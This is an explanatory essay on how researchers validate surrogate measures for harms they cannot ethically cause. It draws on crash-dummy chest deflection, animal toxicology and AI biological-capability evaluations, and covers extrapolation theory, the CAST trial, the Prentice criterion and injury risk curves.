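# Validating surrogate measures when the real harm cannot ethically be caused

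## What is a surrogate measure, and why do some harms need one?

A surrogate measure is something researchers can safely measure as a sign of a harm they cannot ethically cause. The harm it stands for, such as a real injury, poisoning or attack, is called the target harm. Car safety engineers and toxicologists have used surrogates for decades, and people who test AI models for dangerous abilities have recently started using them too. In each field, someone has to show that the surrogate is related to the target harm.

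Chest deflection in a crash dummy is a simple example of a surrogate measure. A crash dummy is a mechanical model of a person, fitted with instruments. When a test car hits a barrier, the seat belt and air bag press on the dummy's chest, and a sensor records how far the breastbone moves towards the spine. This distance is the chest deflection. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* caps it at 63 mm for a dummy the size of an average man (older provisions allow 76 mm). But manufacturers build a dummy's ribs to survive the test. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test* that a dummy yields physical quantities and never an injury. Engineers want to know how many ribs would have broken in a living driver, but finding out directly would mean pressing on living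 people's chests until their ribs broke.

Researchers test donated bodies instead. Kent and Patrie (2004), in *Chest deflection tolerance to blunt anterior loading is sensitive to age*, gathered 93 tests in which experimenters had loaded the chests of donated bodies, and related the deflection of each chest to the number of broken ribs. They warned that this relation holds for deflection measured on a human body, and that they had not shown it carries over to deflection measured on a dummy. Inferring a driver's injuries from a dummy's sensor therefore takes two steps, from the dummy to the dead body and from the dead body to the living one, and either can fail.

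The cut-off for a crash-test reading depends on the dummy, as the current scoring rules of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives cars safety star ratings, show. At a test severity of 35 km/h, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) gives the chest no points once chest compression reaches 42 mm on the Hybrid III, an older and very widely used dummy, or 54 mm on THOR, a newer design. Both dummies represent a man of average size, and both cut-offs refer to a 65-year-old. The dummies differ in build and in what they record (THOR's score uses the largest of four rib readings), so their readings are not equivalent, and neither is much use as a measure of harm until researchers have linked it to injury in people.

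The obvious source of evidence about people is field data, which consists of records of the target harm occurring without an experimenter causing it. Examples include hospital files on crash victims, reports of accidental poisonings, and histories of terrorist attacks.

### Three fields that rely on surrogates

In injury biomechanics, the study of how mechanical loads damage the body, the target harm is an injury such as a fractured skull or a crushed chest. The US Air Force colonel John Stapp rode rocket sleds to measure how much acceleration a person could tolerate, but Xu and colleagues note that volunteer tests are inevitably limited to low speeds and light loads. For heavier blows, researchers turned to anaesthetised animals, whose shape and distribution of mass differ from a person's, and to donated human bodies. Dissatisfied with all of these, they developed crash-test dummies, which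 computer models of the human body now supplement. Standard No. 208, whose stated purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries, relies on forces and accelerations measured on dummies. A manufacturer whose car fails the test may not sell it in the United States, and buyers elsewhere choose between cars using star ratings that come largely from the same kind of measurement.

Toxicologists study poisoning, such as liver damage from a medicine or nerve damage from a pesticide. Researchers may not give people a dose they expect to cause injury, so they give it to animals, most often rodents. Regulators use the results to decide whether a new drug may go into human trials and at what starting dose, and how much of a chemical to tolerate in food or in a workplace. People do eventually take drugs, first as closely watched trial participants and later as patients, but they are exposed to most industrial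 chemicals only through work, pollution or accident. For a few medicines, researchers cannot ethically test even efficacy in people, since a trial of a nerve-agent antidote, for example, would need poisoned participants. A US regulation called the Animal Rule lets developers show efficacy in animals when human efficacy trials are unethical or not feasible.

The newest of the three fields is AI dangerous-capability evaluation, where developers and outside testers check whether a model could help someone do serious damage. The most careful work has been on biological attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives two reasons for this focus in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025): a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and advances in biotechnology have lowered some of the material barriers. Testers may not stage an attack or ask participants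 to make a weapon. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers should rely on proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that seem to need the same abilities as the harmful one.

Some proxies are written tests that a model takes alone. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests built around harmful biological agents or "intentional proxies of those agents". Others involve people, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies", because a real attempt would also depend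 on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

Release decisions already depend on results of this kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Governments also use evaluations. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

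### Four kinds of validity

Asking whether a surrogate is valid can mean several things, and a study may do well on one of them and badly on another.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named for. Suppose a developer reports a model's score on multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods as "laboratory ability". The score may reflect reading and recall, and have little to do with getting an experiment to work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that construct validity is often not established for biological tests of AI, because accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a wet lab, where people handle real materials.

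Internal validity concerns cause and effect within a study. In an uplift study, this means whether access to the AI model caused the difference between the groups. If members of the internet-only group quietly use a chatbot on their phones, the comparison no longer isolates the model's effect, and researchers could miss a real benefit. Paskov and colleagues list this kind of contamination among the standard threats to internal validity.

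Some writers on AI testing use the term more loosely, for whether a score reflects the ability under test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses it this way, and shows that whether a measurement is valid depends heavily on the testers' stated aim. Suppose a cap on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, cuts an AI agent off partway through a task. If the testers wanted to know what the agent can do, the measurement lacks internal validity. If they wanted to know how it performs under that particular token budget, the measurement is sound, but it may not predict performance under a larger one.

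That doubt is about external validity, which is whether a result holds for people, settings and outcomes other than those studied. Xu and colleagues report that the average Chinese man in a 1988 national standard stood about 168 cm tall, against 175.5 cm for the Hybrid III dummy, and they doubt that dummies built on European and American bodies predict injuries equally well elsewhere. Engineers also cannot assume that a risk curve derived mostly from men will fit small women. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), returned to cadaver testing for this reason. *Thoracic Injury Criteria Considerations for the THOR 5th ATD* describes thirty-seven sled tests with the bodies of small women to find out how much load their chests could take.

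A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict the intended outcome. If chest deflection in a crash-test dummy has predictive validity, drivers of cars with low readings should suffer fewer broken ribs than drivers of cars with high readings in crashes of similar severity. This is the closest of the four kinds of validity to what a regulator wants to know, and the hardest to establish, because the outcome has to occur and someone has to record it.

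In parts of AI safety, a surrogate's predictive validity cannot be tested because evaluators have nothing to check the surrogate against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines evidence on whether AI systems could escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity, the broader category that includes predictive validity, because no accepted gold-standard measure exists for the properties in question.

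### A steady reading may still be the wrong one

Whether a surrogate measure is reliable and whether it tracks the harm are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A measure is reliable if it gives the same reading under the same conditions, and laboratories can establish this without knowing anything about injuries.

Crash laboratories calibrate a dummy's chest by swinging a probe of known mass into it at a set speed and checking the response against an allowed range. For one dummy, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the breastbone to move 50 to 58 mm. An April 2009 calibration record published by NHTSA covers a Hybrid III dummy of average male size. The probe struck at 6.77 metres per second and compressed the chest by 64.8 mm. The dummy passed because this was within the allowed range of 63.5 to 72.6 mm.

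That reading is above the 63 mm limit in Standard No. 208, so it would have failed a car in a crash test. The dummy can still pass calibration, because calibration applies a known blow to test the dummy itself, whereas engineers in a crash test rely on the dummy to test the car. Passing calibration means that this dummy behaves like others of its type, but gives no information about ribs.

Reliability still matters, because a reading that varies at random cannot track anything closely. But a more reliable measure can be further from the harm. Donated bodies are closer to the target harm than dummies because their ribs break, but they vary in ways that dummies do not. Kent and Patrie found no effect of the type of loading (belt, air bag or blunt impact) on how much deflection a chest could bear, but they acknowledged that variation between bodies might be hiding one.

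A crash-test dummy could pass every calibration and still measure the wrong thing. Brumbelow, an engineer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, raises this possibility for the chest. Protection against chest injury in frontal crashes has improved less than protection of other body regions, and one possible explanation is that the dummies' measures are insensitive to the main ways real chests get hurt. Better calibration would not fix that. AI testing has the same weakness, because more questions and stricter grading make a score more consistent but do not by themselves connect it to what a person could do in a laboratory, let alone to an attack.

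### Harms that leave a record and harms that do not

Whether researchers can check a surrogate against the real harm depends heavily on how often that harm happens outside experiments. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts US road deaths at 39,254 in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, and many more people survive with injuries that a hospital documents. Researchers can compare these outcomes with measurements from crash dummies, though this takes work because no sensor measured the drivers' chest deflection. Poisonings also show up in hospital admissions, calls to poison centres and reports of side effects from patients taking approved drugs. The doses are often uncertain, but a toxicologist who has seen liver damage in rats can usually look for it in exposed people.

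Biological attacks have left very little data. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 events involving biological weapons among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, about 0.02 per cent. Another list, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of these, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, was fatal, and it killed five people. That is far smaller than the mass-casualty event that worries AI developers. Both lists also end before chatbots came into wide use, so they cannot show whether help from an AI model changes an attacker's chances.

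This scarcity is fortunate, but it leaves AI evaluators without a check available to the other two fields. An engineer who doubts a chest reading can wait for real crashes and compare it with the rib fractures that occur. Waiting is much less useful for checking a proxy task. If a developer releases a model after reassuring results and no attack follows, that is weak evidence that the proxy was right, because deadly biological attacks were already very rare before such models existed. If the developer instead judges the model dangerous and restricts it, the absence of attacks is about equally consistent with a correct alarm and a false one.

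## How could anyone show that a surrogate tracks a harm nobody may cause?

Researchers who rely on a surrogate need a reason to think it resembles the target harm in the respects that matter. To know which respects matter, they seem to need to understand the harm itself, but they use a surrogate because they lack that understanding. Philosophers of science call this the extrapolator's circle. Most of the debate concerns animal experiments, but crash-test engineers face the same problem, because they need to know something about how drivers' ribs break to judge whether a dummy's chest is enough like a driver's.

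### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, describe an animal test as an argument by analogy. An animal and a person share properties a to e. Researchers find that the animal also has property f, for example a tumour after a dose of some chemical, and infer that a person would probably have f too. LaFollette and Shanks think this analogy supports a conclusion about causes only if the shared properties are causal, they are causally connected with f, and the animal and the person have no causally relevant differences.

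The last condition is the hardest to establish. An animal may lack a part that people have (rats have no gall bladder), or the same parts may work together differently. The experiment can also introduce a difference, such as when laboratory rats are exposed to a chemical by a different route than people are. LaFollette and Shanks argue that nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists until someone has tested people, so the animal test's predictive value is uncertain just when researchers want to use it. They do not claim that animals and people always react differently.

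Researchers cannot infer a shared mechanism from a shared function. Rats, pigs and people all get rid of phenol, a toxic compound, by attaching another molecule that makes it easier to excrete. People attach sulphate about 80 per cent of the time and glucuronic acid about 12 per cent. In rats the figures are 45 and 40 per cent, and pigs make little use of sulphate. A researcher who knew only that all three species excrete phenol could not tell which animal is the better model for people on a question that depends on sulphate.

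LaFollette and Shanks conclude that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people but a doubtful means of testing those hypotheses. This is little help to a regulator who has to decide about a pesticide and cannot run a trial that poisons people. Taken strictly, their last condition would also rule out much of ordinary medicine. They acknowledge that genes, development and environment can undermine exact causal similarity even among humans, so a trial in one group of patients would not support a conclusion about another. A usable account has to allow some inference between systems that differ.

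### Comparative process tracing

The philosopher Daniel Steel offered such an account in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He accepted the circle as a test that any method of extrapolation must pass. According to Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), passing it requires that researchers be able to draw the conclusion from partial information about the target that would not reveal the effect on its own.

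In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the model by looking for marks that should appear if it is operating. They then compare the model with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Late stages are the most useful to compare, especially a bottleneck through which every effect on the outcome has to pass.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. Khosrowi lays out the reasoning with a schematic chain:

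C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Here C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is liver cancer, and the letters between them are steps in how the body processes the poison. Suppose that species tend to differ at Z and E, and that aflatoxin can affect cancer only through E. If exposure changes E in people as it does in the animal, then no difference at X, A, Z or B has blocked the effect. Researchers can then conclude that aflatoxin contributes to human cancer without examining those four steps in people.

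People exposed to aflatoxin got more liver cancer, but the same populations had high rates of hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Experiments on animals and human cells helped separate the two causes. Steel considered rats a better guide than mice because rats process aflatoxin more like people do, although researchers have also reported that it causes cancer in infant mice.

Steel's method supports conclusions about the direction of an effect but not its size, which a regulator needs to choose between chest deflection limits of 63 mm and 50 mm. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book, sets out the theorem behind the method. Suppose a factor promotes an outcome in the model, and the mechanism there has no branches pushing in opposite directions. Then the factor also promotes the outcome in the target population if and only if some members of that population,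 however few, have the mechanism undisrupted.

Russo also points out that several mechanisms can generate the same probabilities, so showing that a factor is causally relevant in people does not show how it works in them. This matters more for predicting what a change in dose or design would do than for finding out whether a chemical is dangerous.

Khosrowi's objection is more serious for harms that have never occurred. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already happened, and researchers were trying to attribute the cancers to the exposure. Khosrowi contrasts this with predicting the effect of something new. For example, free bed nets might reduce malaria in one region, and officials might want to know whether they would do the same in another, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, its statistics contain no variation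 in net use, so researchers cannot use them to check whether the mechanism is the same. Officials could find out by handing out nets there, but then they would no longer need the first region's results.

Khosrowi leaves some room for partial checks. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region, or ask residents what they would do with a net. Each check tests one part of the mechanism without triggering all of it.

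Francesco Guala questions how much the method adds. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls it the best analysis available but sees it as a more detailed form of reasoning by analogy, and suggests that people may sometimes extrapolate successfully without it. Guala has also studied the auctions of US broadcasting licences. Economists tried out several auction designs in the laboratory, and the one the government adopted in 1994 worked as they had expected. The real auction was the final test of the laboratory results. Toxicologists cannot ethically run such a test if it risks poisoning people, whereas the government risked only a disappointing auction.

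### Where evidence about the target can come from

Comparing a surrogate with field data is the most direct check, and it can work even when the surrogate has little in common with the target. Doctors once tested women for pregnancy using rabbits, and later frogs, which reacted to human hormones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that these animals were not models of human reproduction. Their reaction was enough for a test because a doctor could find out within months whether the result had been right.

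Field data on harms are seldom so clean. Nobody assigned the exposures at random, so a second cause such as hepatitis B can produce the same pattern. Records of harm alone also can't reveal false alarms. A surrogate that always gave a warning would match every recorded poisoning, so testing it also requires cases in which people came to no harm. And if most of the chemicals in a comparison belong to one family, good agreement is weak evidence about a chemical from another. The section on toxicology covers how well animal results have matched human ones.

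Researchers can also test living people below the level of harm, as they do with volunteers in gentle sled tests. This avoids the need to extrapolate from animals or cadavers, but it does not show what happens at higher levels. A rib's stiffness under a light push does not determine the load at which it breaks, and a body may clear a small dose of a drug through a pathway that a large dose overwhelms. Results at high levels may also fail to predict effects at low ones. LaFollette and Shanks accept that if concentrated sulphuric acid destroys a rat's tissue it will destroy a person's, but they do not think this justifies conclusions about years of exposure to traces of it.

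Deciding what counts as "below the level of harm" can depend on a surrogate. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* (Parkkinen and Williamson, 2020) recounts the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Researchers found the highest dose that did no apparent harm to two species of monkey, then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of that dose. The volunteers had a runaway immune reaction called a cytokine storm, which nobody had seen in the monkeys.

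The developers seemed to have good evidence of a shared causal mechanism, since the part of CD28 outside the cell has the same sequence in those monkeys as in people. According to a later explanation, however, the type of cell that drove the reaction in people lacks CD28 in monkeys. The mechanism that researchers had studied was shared, but people had another one that responded to the same drug. Steel's method depends on a bottleneck that every effect must pass through, and here an effect bypassed it. Evidence that two systems share a pathway is therefore much weaker than evidence that they share all the pathways to the harm, which is hard to get when nobody has yet observed the harm.

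Knowledge of mechanism can help researchers recognize a misleading surrogate. In 1972 Akira Endo and colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs now called statins. It had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and the company nearly abandoned it. Endo's group found that rats respond to the drug by making more of the enzyme it blocks, which cancels the effect. That suggested the drug would work in species without this response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. A count of successes and failures would have shown only that the first animal test had failed. *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (2025) suggests that many researchers still choose animals for reasons other than mechanism, such as past success in a different field and the equipment already available, and argues that this gives many neuroscience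 studies a weak basis for extrapolation.

Where no single surrogate is close enough to the target, researchers can build a chain and check each link against the next. The two steps from crash dummy to donated body to living driver are such a chain. Each comparison is easier to make than the whole leap, and a failure can be traced to a particular link. But a chain of good links can be a poor chain. Suppose that a dummy's readings have a correlation of 0.7 with injuries to donated bodies in matched impacts, and that those injuries have a correlation of 0.7 with injuries to living people. The correlation between the dummy and living people could still be zero. If the two known correlations are r₁ and r₂, the lowest possible value for the third is

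r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

which is −0.02 in this example. With two correlations of 0.9 it is 0.62. The last link also remains a problem, because it joins a surrogate to the target harm and cannot be tested by experiment if the harm is forbidden. Researchers have to support it with field data or an argument about mechanism.

Agreement among different surrogates gives another kind of support. Early in the twentieth century, experimenters found that rabbits on a high-cholesterol diet developed hardened arteries. They did not know enough about the human disease to compare mechanisms, but as the result turned up in more species, it became less likely to depend on a quirk of rabbits. Parkkinen and Williamson attribute the strength of this evidence to differences between the animals that might have changed the result, rather than simply to the number of species. Atanasova's *Validating Animal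 Models* makes a related case in neurobiology, defending the use of many models and protocols. Critics see a crisis in that field because laboratories use different simplified models whose results do not generalise well.

Agreement among surrogates is weak evidence if they share a weakness. TGN1412 appeared safe in two species of monkey but seriously harmed people. In the cholesterol experiments, rats and dogs did not develop the artery disease that other species did, and researchers had to decide whether they were exceptions or a sign that the result might not apply to people. Dogs later responded to compactin much as researchers hoped people would, so they were a poor surrogate for studying whether cholesterol causes artery disease but a good one for testing a drug that lowers it.

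### The arrhythmia trial

All these routes can yield a correlation between a surrogate and an outcome. In one well-documented medical case, doctors acted on a real correlation and did harm.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an initial phase in which doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on 2,309 patients and used heart recordings to see whether the extra beats subsided. They did in 1,727 patients. Only these patients, for whom a drug had already succeeded by the surrogate measure, were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

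After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0 per cent). The drugs did worst on the events doctors had expected them to prevent: 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo died of an arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

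Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the earlier pharmaceutical database on these two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and contained no indication that they increased deaths. One plausible reason is that many heart-attack survivors die even without the drugs, so extra deaths can go unnoticed when there is no placebo group. The trial had fewer patients, but it detected the effect because it included a placebo group.

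### The Prentice criterion

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A variable qualifies only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects that variable is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

To make this usable, Prentice gave a condition that the surrogate should meet. Let x be the treatment a patient receives, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t. The condition is

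λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t)).

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing their treatment gives no further information about their risk. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, so that λ(t | S(t)) differs from λ(t).

A simplified version with a yes-or-no outcome T and a single surrogate value s shows why the condition does the job. The probability of the outcome under treatment x is

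P(T | x) = Σ P(T | s, x) P(s | x),

where the sum runs over all values of s. If the condition holds, P(T | s, x) is just P(T | s), and the treatment appears only in P(s | x). It can then change the risk only by changing how often each surrogate value occurs, and a treatment that leaves the surrogate alone must leave the outcome alone. The reverse inference needs one more assumption. A treatment might shift the surrogate in ways that raise the risk for some patients and lower it equally for others, and Prentice had to exclude such exact cancellations.

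Correlation gives none of this protection, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half of a group of untreated patients have frequent extra beats and a 10 per cent risk of death, while the other half have few and a 2 per cent risk. The average risk is 6 per cent. A drug leaves nine patients in ten with few extra beats, so anyone relying on the correlation would expect the average risk to fall to 2.8 per cent. But if the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, the average rises to 7.8 per cent. Patients with few extra beats still do better than patients with many, in both the treated and untreated groups, so the correlation holds even though the drug increases deaths. Prentice's condition fails because two patients with the same number of extra beats have different risks depending on whether they took the drug.

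A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. In one of Prentice's examples, smoking history might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes but would be useless in a comparison of drugs meant to prevent the disease. The same reasoning applies to injury and poisoning, with car designs or chemicals in place of treatments. Chest deflection would meet the condition if two restraint systems that produced the same deflection always produced the same risk of broken ribs. Kent and Patrie in effect checked this on donated bodies when they looked for a difference between belts, air bags and blunt impacts in how much deflection a chest could bear.

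Choosing a surrogate that satisfies the condition can be difficult even when researchers can observe the true outcome. Prentice considers "advanced breast cancer" as a stand-in for death in trials of screening. The category has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying of the disease, which conflicts with the need to keep it narrow enough that a woman in it has the same risk whether or not she went for screening.

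Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are not straightforward to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are binary. Part of the problem is that the condition asserts the absence of an effect, and a small study may miss a real effect. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, therefore proposed measuring two quantities instead of passing or failing a surrogate. One is the size of the treatment's effect on the true outcome relative to its effect on the surrogate. The other is how strongly the surrogate and true outcome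 are associated in individual patients after adjusting for treatment.

Estimating either quantity requires data in which people received different treatments and researchers recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome. Checking Prentice's condition requires the same data, and Prentice thought researchers would typically need biological arguments as well. For a harm that nobody may cause, data on the true outcome can come only from the field, without random assignment, and for some harms no such data exist. The formal account therefore doesn't remove the extrapolator's circle. The criterion does make precise what researchers assume when they use the surrogate anyway, which is that nothing they plan to compare affects the harm by a route the surrogate misses.

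### Validation by a network of predictions

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem because they measure traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. The classic treatment is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which addresses cases where no single outcome is an adequate standard for judging a test.

One of their examples is a questionnaire whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is all that matters if the psychologist only wants to predict sweating, but if the psychologist says the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist can test the two interpretations because they lead to different predictions, for instance about whether high scorers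 would also sweat at a threat to their finances.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that link an unobserved trait to other traits and to things people can observe. Validating a test means deriving predictions from the network and checking them. No single result settles whether the test measures the trait, but confidence grows as predictions succeed that would have been surprising if it measured something else. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed, and researchers need to do further work to find out which.

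This approach suits a forbidden harm better than Prentice's criterion does, because researchers can make progress without observing the harm under controlled conditions. A theory of chest injury, for example, predicts that faster impacts will produce more deflection, that donated bodies with more deflection will have more broken ribs, and that older bodies will break at smaller deflections. Engineers can check all of these predictions without hurting anyone. But confirming many predictions that are safe to test does not guarantee that the one they may not test is correct. Doctors also had a plausible network of predictions about extra heartbeats, but the prediction that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths was wrong.

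Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden went further in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and that a network of correlations is the wrong thing to require. By that standard, dummies' chest measures are poor if they are as insensitive as Brumbelow suggests they may be, no matter how many predictions they fit.

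## How do tests on dead bodies become an injury reading on a crash dummy?

To link a dummy's chest reading to a driver's rib injuries, engineers first test volunteers and donated bodies, then build a dummy that responds roughly as a human body would. They put the dummy through the same impacts as the donated bodies and fit a curve relating its readings to the bodies' injuries.

### Volunteers and donated bodies

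John Stapp ran rocket-sled tests to learn how to keep pilots safe in crashes, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2018). Doctors had believed that a person could probably survive no more than 17 or 18 g for an instant (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). In a June 1951 run, the sled went from 88.6 mph (143 km/h) to a stop in 18 feet (5.5 metres), and Stapp briefly endured 48 g, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2018). In December 1954 he reached 632 mph before braking. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* gives the peak load on that run as 40 g, while Reichhardt's *The Human Crash Test Dummy* (2010) gives 46.2 g. The U.S. Air Force's *60 years later* reports that the ride left Stapp with bruises, blisters and temporary blindness, so it was not strictly below the level of injury.

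These runs showed that people can tolerate far more than doctors had thought, but they could not show where serious injury begins. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, NHTSA, 1998) adds that most volunteers have been military personnel, who may not resemble other drivers, and that researchers can attach instruments only to the outside of their bodies.

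For the neck, researchers tested volunteers up to the threshold of pain and donated bodies beyond it, according to a revised report under the same title by Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999). The limit for bending backwards comes from a single injury, in a small body whose neck ligaments were damaged at a moment of 47.5 newton-metres. The researchers scaled this up to 57 for a man of average size. Bending the neck forwards caused no injuries, so they set the limit at the largest moment they had measured, 190 newton-metres, though the true tolerance may be well above that.

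Eppinger and colleagues studied chest injuries using 71 sled tests from three laboratories. In each test, experimenters put a donated body in the driver's position, restrained it with some combination of belts, air bag and knee padding, and subjected it to a simulated frontal crash. Accelerometers on the spine recorded how quickly the body slowed down. Bands around the chest recorded its changing outline, from which the researchers calculated deflection at five places. Afterwards they X-rayed and dissected the body and graded its injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Grade 3 is serious, and every chest injury of that grade or above in these tests involved broken ribs or related tears in soft tissue.

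The team dropped eight of the 71 tests. In four, the head had struck the sun visor, which raised the spinal acceleration for a reason unrelated to the chest. In the other four, the bodies had grade 5 injuries, although bodies in similar but faster tests had less severe injuries. The team suspected that laboratories had reported the autopsies differently. That may well be right, but dropping results because the injuries look too severe for the load also makes the relation between load and injury look more consistent than it may be.

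### Making a dummy respond like a body

To give dummy designers a target, researchers strike several donated bodies in the same way and plot a response for each, such as the force on the chest against its deflection. Because the bodies differ in size, researchers often rescale each curve to estimate what a body of standard size would have produced. They then draw a band around the curves, called a response corridor, and a dummy meets the requirement if its own curve stays inside.

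The width of the corridor depends on how researchers draw it. Hynd, Carroll and colleagues (2013) explain in *Biofidelity requirements for the THORAX project* that a band enclosing every response can be so wide that it gives designers little guidance. A band one standard deviation either side of the average may be narrower, but if the few bodies tested happened to respond alike, it can be too narrow for any dummy to stay inside. Researchers can also compare the dummy with the average statistically. Its grade then depends on how much the bodies varied, so a good dummy may score worse against consistent data than against scattered data.

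The Hybrid III did well by this standard. Xu and colleagues report that the responses of its head, neck, chest and knees all fell within the range of the cadaver data. But a dummy can match that data and still respond wrongly to the belts and air bags in a modern car. In the chest tests a pendulum struck the breastbone at 4.3 or 6.7 metres per second. Belts and air bags compress the dummy's chest more slowly, at about 2 to 3.5 metres per second in the 30 mph (48 km/h) sled tests that Eppinger and colleagues cite. The same paper cites earlier work suggesting that the Hybrid III's chest is stiffer than a person's at such speeds. A chest that is too stiff moves too little, so the reading would understate the injury.

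Hynd and colleagues were setting requirements for the chest of a new European crash dummy. They found no existing set of cadaver tests that was ideal for current restraints, which tighten the belt early in a crash and then limit its force. So they chose a wide range of test conditions, hoping that a dummy that did well in all of them would also do well in a modern car.

### Fitting an injury risk curve

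To estimate the probability of injury at a given dummy reading, researchers run matched tests, in which a donated body and a dummy go through the same impact. They pair the dummy's reading with the body's injuries. If the dummy's chest deflects 48 mm in a sled test that broke eight of the body's ribs, the test counts as an injury at 48 mm, even if the body's own chest deflected by a different amount. The dummy's chest does not have to deflect by the same amount as a person's, as long as its readings rise and fall with the injuries.

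*Development of thoracic injury risk functions for the THOR ATD* uses this method, putting the bodies and the dummy through identical frontal and angled sled tests. When nobody has run the dummy tests, a computer model can sometimes replace them. *Investigation of Injury Risk Functions of THOR-AV 50th Percentile Male Dummy* (2025) does this for a newer version of THOR, though it notes that a full set of physical tests might give more accurate curves. If no curve exists for the dummy, *Road vehicles* (2021), a report from the international standards body ISO, considers whether a curve for donated bodies can be used instead, depending on the dummy's biofidelity.

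A common form for the curve is the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where p is the probability of injury and x is the measured quantity. Researchers choose a and b to make the injuries and non-injuries they observed as probable as possible. For serious chest injury with the Hybrid III, Eppinger and colleagues give

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.7124 − 0.0475D)),

where D is the chest deflection in millimetres. At the current US limit of 63 mm, the exponent is 3.7124 − 2.9925, or about 0.72. Since e^0.72 is about 2.05, p is 1/3.05, or 33 per cent. At 50 mm the risk is 21 per cent, and at 76 mm it is 47 per cent. The curve even gives a risk of 2.4 per cent when the chest does not move, because a logistic curve never reaches zero.

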